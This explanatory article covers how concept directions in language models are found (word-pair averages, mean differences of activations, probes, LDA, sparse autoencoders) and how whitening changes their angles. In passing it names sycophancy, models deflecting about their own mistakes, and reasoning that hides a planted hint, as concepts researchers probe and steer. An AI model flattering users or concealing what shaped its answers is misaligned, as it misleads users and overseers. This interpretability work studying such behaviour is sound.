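# How concept directions in language models are identified, and how whitening changes them

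## What is a concept direction in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents words and contexts as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands long. A concept direction is a vector along which the model's representation changes when one concept changes and everything else stays the same, such as from male to female or from English to French. Researchers look for these directions so they can measure a concept inside a model and change what the model writes. Both uses rely on the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, which depend on a choice of how to measure them that training does not determine.

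### From text to a probability

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts with its own vector, which a stack of layers then revises. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Işık (2026), in Stanford lecture slides, describes attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons, which extract features from the current vector. In the slides' example, a perceptron processes the name Michael Jordan. One matrix tests the vector for "Michael", for "Jordan" and for the two together, a second matrix converts the positive results into a vector for "plays basketball", and the layer adds that vector to the stream. The example assumes that a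 fact can be a vector that a layer adds, and this assumption needs testing.

After the last layer the model has a vector λ(x), the context embedding, which it has computed from the text so far, x. It also holds a fixed vector γ(y), the unembedding vector, for every token y that could come next. Stacked together, these form the unembedding matrix. To score a token, the model multiplies λ(x) and γ(y) coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

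P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

Take an invented model with three tokens and two dimensions, and suppose the text "Elizabeth II was England's" gives λ(x) = (−0.5, 0.5).

| Token y | γ(y) | Score λ(x)·γ(y) | exp(score) | P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 24% |
| queen | (1, 3) | 1 | 2.72 | 67% |
| roi | (3, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 9% |

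A real model computes the same sum over a far larger vocabulary. λ(x) and γ(y) have the same number of coordinates but belong to different spaces, one for contexts and one for output words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) base their theory on this distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A concept can have a direction in each space, and nothing so far guarantees that the two directions match.

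### Why angles need an inner product

Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives (0, 2), the male-to-female difference in the toy model. Subtracting "king" from "roi" gives (2, 0), the English-to-French difference. Such differences matter because they control relative probabilities. When one divides P(queen | x) by P(king | x), the softmax denominators cancel, and what remains is

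log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Here the right-hand side is 1, so "queen" is about 2.7 times as likely as "king".

An inner product is a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number, and it can be used to compute lengths and angles. The dot product, the multiply-and-add rule above, is the familiar example. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the toy model the gender and language differences are orthogonal, but this alone doesn't show that gender and language are independent in the model.

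Now suppose we replace every unembedding vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every context embedding (c, d) with (c, d − c). The context embedding becomes (−0.5, 1), and the three tokens move to (2, 1), (4, 3) and (4, 1). The two changes cancel in the inner product, so the scores are still 0, 1 and −1, and every probability in every context stays the same. But the gender difference is now (2, 2) and the language difference is (2, 0), so the angle between them has dropped from 90 degrees to 45.

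More generally, Park and colleagues show that applying any invertible matrix A to the unembedding vectors, and the inverse transpose of A to the context embeddings, leaves the softmax unchanged. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities, so it does not determine a unique set of coordinates. "Similar" and "independent" therefore have no meaning in such a space until somebody chooses an inner product. An inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix, and choosing a different M can change which vectors are orthogonal. Ordinary cosines can still be useful, but they need a justification that the softmax does not provide.

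The spread of the vectors themselves might supply one. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and is the average product of their deviations from their means. Across the three original tokens, the first coordinates are 1, 1, 3 and the second are 1, 3, 1, so their covariance is about −0.44. Adding a fourth token, "reine", at (3, 3) makes the covariance zero, because a French word in this vocabulary is then as likely to be feminine as an English one. The covariance matrix, written Σ, contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the covariances zero and the variances equal.

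### King, queen and the analogy test

The idea that concepts are directions comes from word vectors, which predate today's language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the vectors that a small recurrent network had learned from news text. They noticed that "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and that king − man + woman was very near "queen". To test this, they wrote 8,000 questions about grammar of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", computed b − a + c, and chose the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result. With their largest vectors, they answered 39.6% correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. In the same year, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) designed new models to make this arithmetic more accurate in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations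 in Vector Space*.

Scores rose quickly, and Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reported 75% on 19,544 questions, using vectors fitted to word co-occurrence counts from 42 billion tokens. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. The older set drew heavily on a few relations, and more than half of its semantic questions were about capital cities. GloVe vectors that they trained scored 80.4% on the older set and 28.5% on BATS. The vectors were the same, so the drop must come from the questions. The vectors did relatively well on plurals and verb endings but mostly failed on synonyms and part–whole relations.

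The arithmetic also depends on a convention that the three words in the question cannot count as answers. Without this rule, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that the nearest word to the computed point was the third question word in 93% of cases. So for "man is to woman as king is to what?", the arithmetic without the rule tends to return "king". For plurals, ignoring the first pair and picking the third word's nearest neighbour gave the right answer 70% of the time.

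Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) argued in *Analogies minus analogy test* that the problem lay mainly in the analogy test. They compared the vector differences within correctly matched pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, with those within shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing. If the vectors separated only countries in general from capitals in general, shuffling the pairs would not make the differences less parallel. In several standard sets of word vectors, the true differences were more parallel than the shuffled ones. The regularity is real but much weaker than the king-and-queen example suggests.

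### Three senses of "linear"

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common much later. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits its spread to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which described neural networks as representing features of their input as directions. The survey counts 11 new papers with the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

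Those papers do not all mean the same thing by it. Park and colleagues separate three senses:

- The differences lie along one line: "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and every similar pair point the same way.
- A linear probe can recover the concept. A probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples. It takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and gives, for instance, the log-odds that the next word is French.
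- Adding a vector to the model's internal representation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Changing a model's output in this way is called steering.

Park and colleagues prove that the three senses fit together under a suitable inner product, though only at the model's last layer. In practice, a direction that fits one sense may not fit the others. If French texts in the training examples were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness as well. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that in image models, there may be no consistent direction for manipulating a concept even where a classifier separates its values. Lee and colleagues add that a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that later computation uses it.

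A failed linear probe can also mislead, because the model may represent the same information linearly in different terms. Lee and colleagues recount the case of OthelloGPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

A typical failure of steering is the off-target effect, a change in a concept other than the intended one. The toy model shows how easily this can happen. In the original coordinates, adding the gender difference (0, 2) to the context embedding raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" from 1 to 5 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" at −1, so the intervention changes gender but not language. In the second set of coordinates, the gender difference is (2, 2), and adding it raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" from −1 to 3. The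 two versions gave identical predictions before the intervention. The off-target effect occurs because the method adds a vector from the word space to the context space, which is safe only in some coordinates.

Language models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a finite set of examples may therefore also reflect other features that co-occurred with the target concept in those examples, even if the model represents that concept linearly.

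### Are all concepts directions, or only some?

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis, a distinction most later writers use. The strong form is that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, and the weak form is that some features are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

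The best-known evidence against the strong form comes from how models represent the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in calendar order around a circle. A line cannot do this, because Sunday, at one end, must also sit next to Monday, at the other. The circle also appears to meet the paper's criterion for a truly multi-dimensional feature, which is that no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circle to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues still call the feature linear in a looser sense, since the circle lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

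In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the ring of days in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the days were seven separate states. Positions between days did not encode the time of day either. Moving halfway to the next day shifted the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a "late–early" direction off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore behaved much as a concept direction should. These results weaken the reading of the ring as a continuous scale, but they do little to support the strong form, because seven points on a circle still don't lie on a line.

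*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a different defence of the strong form by showing that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. It also notes that "linear" can mean either that each feature has its own direction or that representations add and scale as vectors do. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the additive reading as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the model's hidden state and each c is the vector for one concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. In the toy model, the question is whether the 90-degree and 45-degree versions count as one representation or two.

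Few researchers now defend the strong form outright. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformers but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. Lee and colleagues list further counterexamples, including numbers represented as spirals and, in an older kind of network, a token's position in a sequence represented as concentric shells.

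The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a feature that is not a direction was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for every claim, and whether it concerns the presence of information or its use. The feature needs to be specified because one label can refer to different things. "Gender" means the change from "king" to "queen" in Park and colleagues' work on LLaMA-2, but in a study of Claude 3 Sonnet it means gender bias in sentences such as one about a nurse. A direction for the first need not be a direction for the second.

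## How are concept directions found?

Most methods start with examples sorted into two groups, such as male and female words or honest and dishonest answers, and compute one direction from the two sets of vectors. Some formulas give the direction in which the groups differ on average, while others give the direction that best separates them. These directions are often different, which matters when a researcher uses the same vector to read a concept and then to steer the model.

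### Averaging over word pairs

The simplest method needs only the unembedding matrix and a list of counterfactual pairs. One subtracts the vector of one word from the vector of the other and averages the results:

d = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ⁺) − γ(yᵢ⁻)]

Here yᵢ⁻ and yᵢ⁺ are the two words in pair i, such as "king" and "queen", and n is the number of pairs. Park and colleagues computed such directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, whose unembedding vectors have 4,096 coordinates. They used 63 pairs for singular to plural, 11 for male to female, and only four for pronoun to possessive ("he" to "his").

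The method assumes that all the other differences between paired words cancel out in the average. With a single pair, those differences remain. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that "king" and "queen" can stand for male and female, for words starting with k and words starting with q, or for neighbouring cards in a deck. Adding "man" and "woman" weakens the last two readings. But averaging can't remove a difference that most of the pairs share. For example, one of Park and colleagues' pairs for frequent to infrequent words is "bad" and "terrible". If rare synonyms tend to be more intense, the direction will capture intensity as well as rarity.

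The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so d would be the same if "king" were matched with "actress" and "actor" with "queen". Pairing the words only helps keep the two lists balanced.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, first scale each difference to length one:

d = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) / ‖aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻‖

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the vectors of two antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel", and ‖·‖ means length. The vectors come from the embedding matrix, which holds each token's starting vector, and each of the 28 scales uses ten pairs.

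Suppose two pairs give the differences (0, 1) and (4, 3). Their plain average is (2, 2), which is closer in direction to the second difference because that one is five times as long. After scaling to length one, the differences are (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and their average, (0.4, 0.8), points midway between them. Scaling stops one extreme pair from dominating, but it also gives full weight to pairs whose words hardly differ, and those differences may be mostly noise. Nguyen and Leng derive the same formula for activations by assuming that the scaled differences scatter symmetrically around the true direction, like a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Under that assumption, the formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the direction.

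### Concepts that single words cannot express

Both formulas need words that the model stores as single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. Other tokens are part of several words. The token for the French word "est" (east), for example, also begins "estuary" and "estrogen". Park and colleagues could leave out the split words, but they had no way to fix the shared tokens, which they say add a lot of noise.

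A more serious limit is that many concepts depend on context. Nguyen and Leng note that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also depends on context. The reply "You're right" is sycophantic if the user is wrong but accurate if the user is right. Both cases use the same tokens, which have the same unembedding vectors, so subtracting one case's vectors from the other's gives zero. A method for finding sycophancy has to compare vectors that the model computes from whole texts.

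### Averaging over texts

For such concepts, researchers run the model on two groups of texts and record its activations, here the residual-stream vectors at a chosen layer. For each text, they keep the vector at the last token or average over several tokens. The direction is again a difference of means:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean activation for texts with the concept, and μ₀ is the mean for texts without it. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) notes that this method needs no matched pairs. However, it works only for concepts with two values, not for graded ones.

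Careful researchers match the texts anyway, because v includes every average difference between the two groups. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios about honesty. In each one, the instructions tell the model that it made a specific mistake earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Both answers concern the same mistake, so the topic largely cancels out of v.

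Length is harder to control. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) looked for a sentiment direction using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They also computed a length direction by comparing longer messages with shorter ones. In one model, AfroLlama, the Yoruba sentiment direction at an early layer had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.997 with the length direction. Steering with it would have changed something much closer to length than to sentiment.

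A related method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between paired activations to find the line along which they vary most. This method needs matched pairs, and it doesn't determine which direction along the line represents the concept, so the researcher needs a separate rule to choose the sign. Nguyen and Leng compared it with their average of scaled differences on LLaMA-2 7B. The PCA vector for female made "queen" less likely relative to "king", and the one for uppercase also had the opposite of the intended effect. The averaged vectors had the intended effect for both concepts.

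### Training a classifier

A logistic-regression probe takes the same labelled activations but fits a formula for the probability that an activation h belongs to the group with the concept:

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as likely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The concept direction is w scaled to length one. The method assumes that a flat boundary can separate the groups. Because it uses every activation, not just the two means, it can separate groups better than the mean difference, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes. But it also picks up any correlated feature that helps predict the labels.

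With more coordinates than examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly and still do poorly on new examples. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) planted hints to wrong answers in exam questions and trained probes to detect whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. A probe's score was how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The training score was always 1.00, but the score on new questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, was between 0.61 and 0.70.

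Probes can also fail for technical reasons. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) trained probes on Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. Average accuracy exceeded 99% on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, but on Gemma-2-9b accuracy was 50% for 25 of the concepts. Acharya and colleagues suspect that the way Gemma scales its activations interacted badly with the probes' inputs, which they had not centred on zero.

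Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives the direction of the classifier in a single formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. LDA assumes that each group forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that both clouds have the same covariance. When one writes out the log-odds for two such clouds, the squared terms in h cancel, and what remains is

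log [P(concept | h) / P(no concept | h)] = h·Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) + constant.

If the assumptions hold, no classifier can do better. Σ is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries when h has 4,096 coordinates. With too few examples, the estimate has no inverse unless one adds a correction.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares LDA with a simpler probe that scores an activation by its dot product with the mean difference. LDA differs only in putting the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ between the two vectors, which is equivalent to whitening both vectors and then taking their dot product.

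### Why the best reader is a poor steering vector

Take an invented layer with two coordinates, the first for sentiment and the second for length. Pleased and annoyed messages have the same average length, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, however, longer messages also tend to have a higher first coordinate, with a correlation of 0.8. With both variances equal to 1, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

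Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]].

The discriminant direction is then Σ⁻¹(1, 0) ≈ (2.78, −2.22). A high first coordinate might mean that a message expresses pleasure or only that it is long. The negative second number helps the classifier detect pleasure by subtracting the part of the first coordinate that length explains.

The same number is a problem for steering. To compare the two vectors fairly, we can scale the discriminant direction to (1, −0.8), so that both raise the sentiment coordinate by 1.

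| Direction | Accuracy when reading sentiment | Change in sentiment when steering | Change in length when steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 69% | +1 | 0 |
| Discriminant (1, −0.8) | 80% | +1 | −0.8 |

The accuracies assume Gaussian groups of equal size. Steering along the discriminant direction, which classifies messages more accurately, makes the text more pleased but also shorter, although pleased messages are no shorter than annoyed ones. If pleasure and length have correlation ρ, this direction is proportional to (1, −ρ), so the unwanted effect on length grows with the strength of the correlation and always has the opposite sign.

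Neuroimaging researchers had this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. In one example, the first sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second reading removes the heartbeat. But the pattern is (1, 0), because the second sensor records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used large filter weights to locate the source of a brain signal could therefore operate in the wrong place.

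They also show that, for a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. In the sentiment example, multiplying the filter (2.78, −2.22) by Σ gives back the pattern (1, 0). Probe weights and discriminant directions are filters, while a mean difference is a pattern. Steering calls for a pattern because it imitates how a concept appears in the activations.

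Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues tested the distinction on image-recognition networks in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). They inserted artificial features into images, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image's activations with and without the feature to find the true direction. At every convolutional layer of one network, VGG16, classifier weights separated the two groups of images better, but the mean difference was closer to the true direction. The true direction was itself a difference of activations, which favours the mean difference somewhat, though it is also the change that steering is supposed to reproduce.

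The two kinds of vector also transform differently when the coordinates change. Multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix A multiplies the mean difference by A, but it multiplies the discriminant direction by the inverse transpose of A. Unembedding vectors and context embeddings have the same relationship, which is why adding a vector from one space to the other was safe only in some coordinates. The filter and pattern point the same way for every concept only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is after whitening.

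The mean difference is the right pattern only if the two sets of examples are otherwise alike on average. If the pleased messages had been longer on average, the mean difference would also have included length, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ would not have corrected this. Real models also transform an added vector in later layers, so the example can't show which method steers best in practice.

### Sparse autoencoders

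A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions at once, without labels. It is a small network that re-expresses each activation h as a combination of features, most of which are inactive at any time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the standard form:

z = f(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ |zⱼ|

The encoder computes the feature values z, which far outnumber the coordinates of h. The function f typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ. The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second, with strength β, penalises feature values above zero. Each row of W_dec is a decoder vector, which one feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. Researchers use these vectors as concept directions.

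Each feature also has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the encoder vector works like a filter and the decoder vector like a pattern, so the decoder vector is the natural choice for steering. The two vectors can point in different directions, so *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures the cosine between them. It also measures how crowded each decoder vector is, meaning how close its nearest neighbours are. Steering along a crowded vector also moves the activation along its neighbours.

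Researchers train an SAE on a large collection of activations, assuming that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The loss doesn't require features to match concepts that people have names for. To find a feature for gender or tense, researchers still need labelled examples, and they usually pick the feature whose activity differs most between the two labelled groups. Acharya and colleagues did this for the 27 concepts on Gemma-2-2b, and the same feature had the largest difference for five of them. That feature presumably responds to something more general than any of the five. When they took the top five features for each concept, 84 of the 135 choices were unique.

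SAEs can also show what a mean difference contains. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trained SAEs with 16 features on steering vectors from individual examples, then passed mean-difference vectors through them. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but they used 9 to 14 of the 16 features. By this measure, a mean difference with a single label is a mixture of many components. The exact number is less informative than the presence of several, because a different SAE might divide the vector differently.

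### Checking a direction

Any two groups of vectors have a mean difference, even if the groups are arbitrary. A direction therefore needs to be tested on examples that were not used to find it.

Park and colleagues used a leave-one-out test on their 27 concepts. To test "actor" and "actress", they computed the male-to-female direction from the other ten pairs and measured how far the difference between the two words extended along it. They repeated this for every pair, and also measured the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words along each concept's direction. For all these measurements they used the causal inner product, an alternative to the dot product based on the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Counterfactual pairs were substantially more aligned with their concept's direction than random pairs. Park and colleagues name "thing to part", with pairs such as "bus" and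 "seats", as the only exception, though their appendix refers to "some concepts, such as" this one. Word vectors had also mostly failed on part–whole analogies in BATS.

However, random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, because a concept can pass the test if its words merely form two separate clusters. Fournier and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the pairs.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues tested whether directions computed from word pairs can also distinguish passages of text. The French-to-Spanish direction separated random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male-to-female direction did not. This is better evidence that the French-to-Spanish direction concerns language, because the passages were not translations of each other and were not used to compute the direction.

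Said and colleagues tested whether directions computed from texts would stay the same with a new sample. They repeatedly split 15 topics into two sets, computed a mean difference from each and took the cosine between the two. With last-token activations from four models, the average cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa, and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment at the same layers. In the model with an average cosine of 0.10 for Yoruba, a probe was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An accurate probe therefore does not show that the data determine a stable direction.

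A stable direction may still not represent the intended concept. The AfroLlama direction that nearly coincided with text length had a split-half cosine of 0.94, among the highest in the study. Researchers need to check both that a direction is reproducible and that it does not follow a simpler property of the texts.

### How far the methods agree

In some recent comparisons, the choice of formula makes little difference. Herbster and colleagues compared their logistic-regression directions with mean differences from the same data, and reported cosines of at least 0.98 for compassion but as low as 0.80 for honesty. The close match may be due to the penalty on large weights, because the logistic-regression direction approaches the mean difference when the penalty is strong and the groups are of equal size. A cosine of 0.80 still allows a sizeable off-target effect. In the sentiment example,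 the mean difference and the discriminant direction have a cosine of 0.78.

Nguyen and Leng found that plain and scaled mean differences of activations pointed in very similar directions, even with six examples, and that PCA directions were much less similar to either. Said and colleagues measured how much mean differences and probe weights changed from one half of the data to the other. Mean differences were more stable in all 23 comparisons, and the gap was clearly above zero in 17 of them. The probes used one fixed penalty, and a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

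The choice of data can affect a concept direction more than the choice of formula. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues built two mean-difference vectors for acknowledging a hint, one from the model's own reasoning and one from template sentences. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.80 on Gemma-3 12B, but 0.26 and −0.01 on two smaller models, where random directions would give about 0. Steering had little effect on the smaller models, so there may have been no usable direction to find in them.

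Nguyen and colleagues also made two vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each until adding it made the model likely to produce a chosen text. These were nearly orthogonal to the mean differences, but when Gemma-3 12B answered questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, all four vectors raised the share of answers that acknowledged the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. Successful steering therefore does not show that a vector is the model's only direction for a concept, because very different vectors can have similar effects on the measured behaviour.

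## What does whitening do to a set of vectors?

Whitening removes the correlations between coordinates and sets the variance in every direction to 1. The usual formula is

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), for example, applies this formula to the unembedding vectors of the model Gemma 2B, with μ and Σ computed from the whole vocabulary. The formula compresses directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so it changes the angles between them. Several simpler normalisations do part of the same job.

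### From centring to full whitening

Centring subtracts the mean, μ, from every vector, which moves the origin to the mean. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. If the mean is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine becomes −1. Centring doesn't change the difference between two vectors, because μ cancels, so it doesn't change a concept direction computed from differences between paired words or group means.

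Scaling every vector to length one leaves all cosines as they were, and matters only for later calculations such as averages.

Another option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, note that this gives every coordinate a variance of 1 but does not remove correlations. In the earlier example, sentiment and length each already had variance 1, and their correlation was 0.8, so this step would change nothing. The variance would still be 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1).

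Dealing with such diagonals requires the eigenvectors of Σ, or principal components, which are perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. Mu and Viswanath's 2018 method "all-but-the-top", described in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), subtracts the mean and deletes the few components with the largest variance. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, object that this discards information and that the number of components to delete depends on the model.

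Full whitening divides each vector's component along each eigenvector of the covariance matrix by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. This is reversible as long as no eigenvalue is zero, so it deletes no information.

### How cosines change

Suppose the covariance matrix is diag(9, 1), so the standard deviation is 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Whitening a difference between vectors then divides its first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.8 to 0. Whitening can also raise the cosine, as it does from 0 to 0.8 when (1, 1) and (−1, 1) become (1/3, 1) and (−1/3, 1).

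| Treatment | Cosine of (3, 1) and (3, −1) | Cosine of (1, 1) and (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, or scaling to length one | 0.8 | 0 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0.8 |
| Deleting the top component | −1 | 1 |

Whitening can therefore create similarity as well as remove it. The first pair was similar because the vectors shared a large component in the high-variance direction, which whitening shrinks. The second pair differed only in that direction, so shrinking it makes the two vectors more similar. Deleting the top component has a more extreme effect on both pairs. Whether the new cosines are better depends on what the high-variance direction contains.

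### Many whitening matrices, one set of angles

Σ^(−1/2) is one of many matrices that whiten the vectors. A matrix W whitens them if WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, the general condition given by Kessy and colleagues. If W meets this condition and Q is a rotation, with or without a reflection, then QᵀQ = I and QW also meets the condition, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW. There are infinitely many rotations, so there are infinitely many whitening matrices.

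Three are common. Write Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ contains the eigenvalues.

- PCA whitening uses Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. It rotates the vectors onto the principal components and rescales each component.
- ZCA whitening uses UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which equals Σ^(−1/2). It does the same and then rotates back. Kessy and colleagues prove that this form keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals, in mean squared distance.
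- Cholesky whitening uses Lᵀ, where L is a lower triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ⁻¹. The result depends on the order of the coordinates.

The inner product of two whitened vectors is

(Wu)ᵀ(Wv) = uᵀWᵀWv = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

This expression does not contain W, so all whitening matrices give the same lengths and angles. It is the inner product uᵀMv from the first section with M = Σ⁻¹. Park and colleagues estimate their causal inner product this way, with Σ as the covariance of the unembedding vectors, because they want concepts that can vary independently to be orthogonal.

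The choice of W matters only when individual coordinates matter, so a researcher who only wants the cosine between two concept directions can use any of the three forms. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on small synthetic images with correlated pixels and tested whether 16 explanation methods could identify the pixels that mattered. ZCA whitening improved the explanations more than Cholesky whitening did. *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (2020) notes that the three forms also perform differently when a network applies them to its own activations during training.

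Whitened angles also survive the change of coordinates that altered the angles in the toy model. If one multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix A, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, and

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

With the four tokens "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the gender and language differences are orthogonal after whitening in both versions of the toy model, including the one where they were 45 degrees apart before whitening. But the angle still depends on which vectors are used to compute Σ, including vectors that aren't used to compute either difference. Without "reine", the whitened cosine between the same two differences is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

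### Why the spread is uneven

A set of vectors is anisotropic if it varies more in some directions than in others. Researchers also use the word for vectors that crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words have high cosines. Ono and colleagues measured this crowding as the average cosine among 2,000 sampled vectors. The average was 0.06 for word2vec's word vectors, 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2, where almost any two vectors point in nearly the same direction. After ZCA whitening, the average was at most 0.04 for all seven models they tested. Part of this drop comes from centring, which by itself brings the average dot product between different vectors close to zero.

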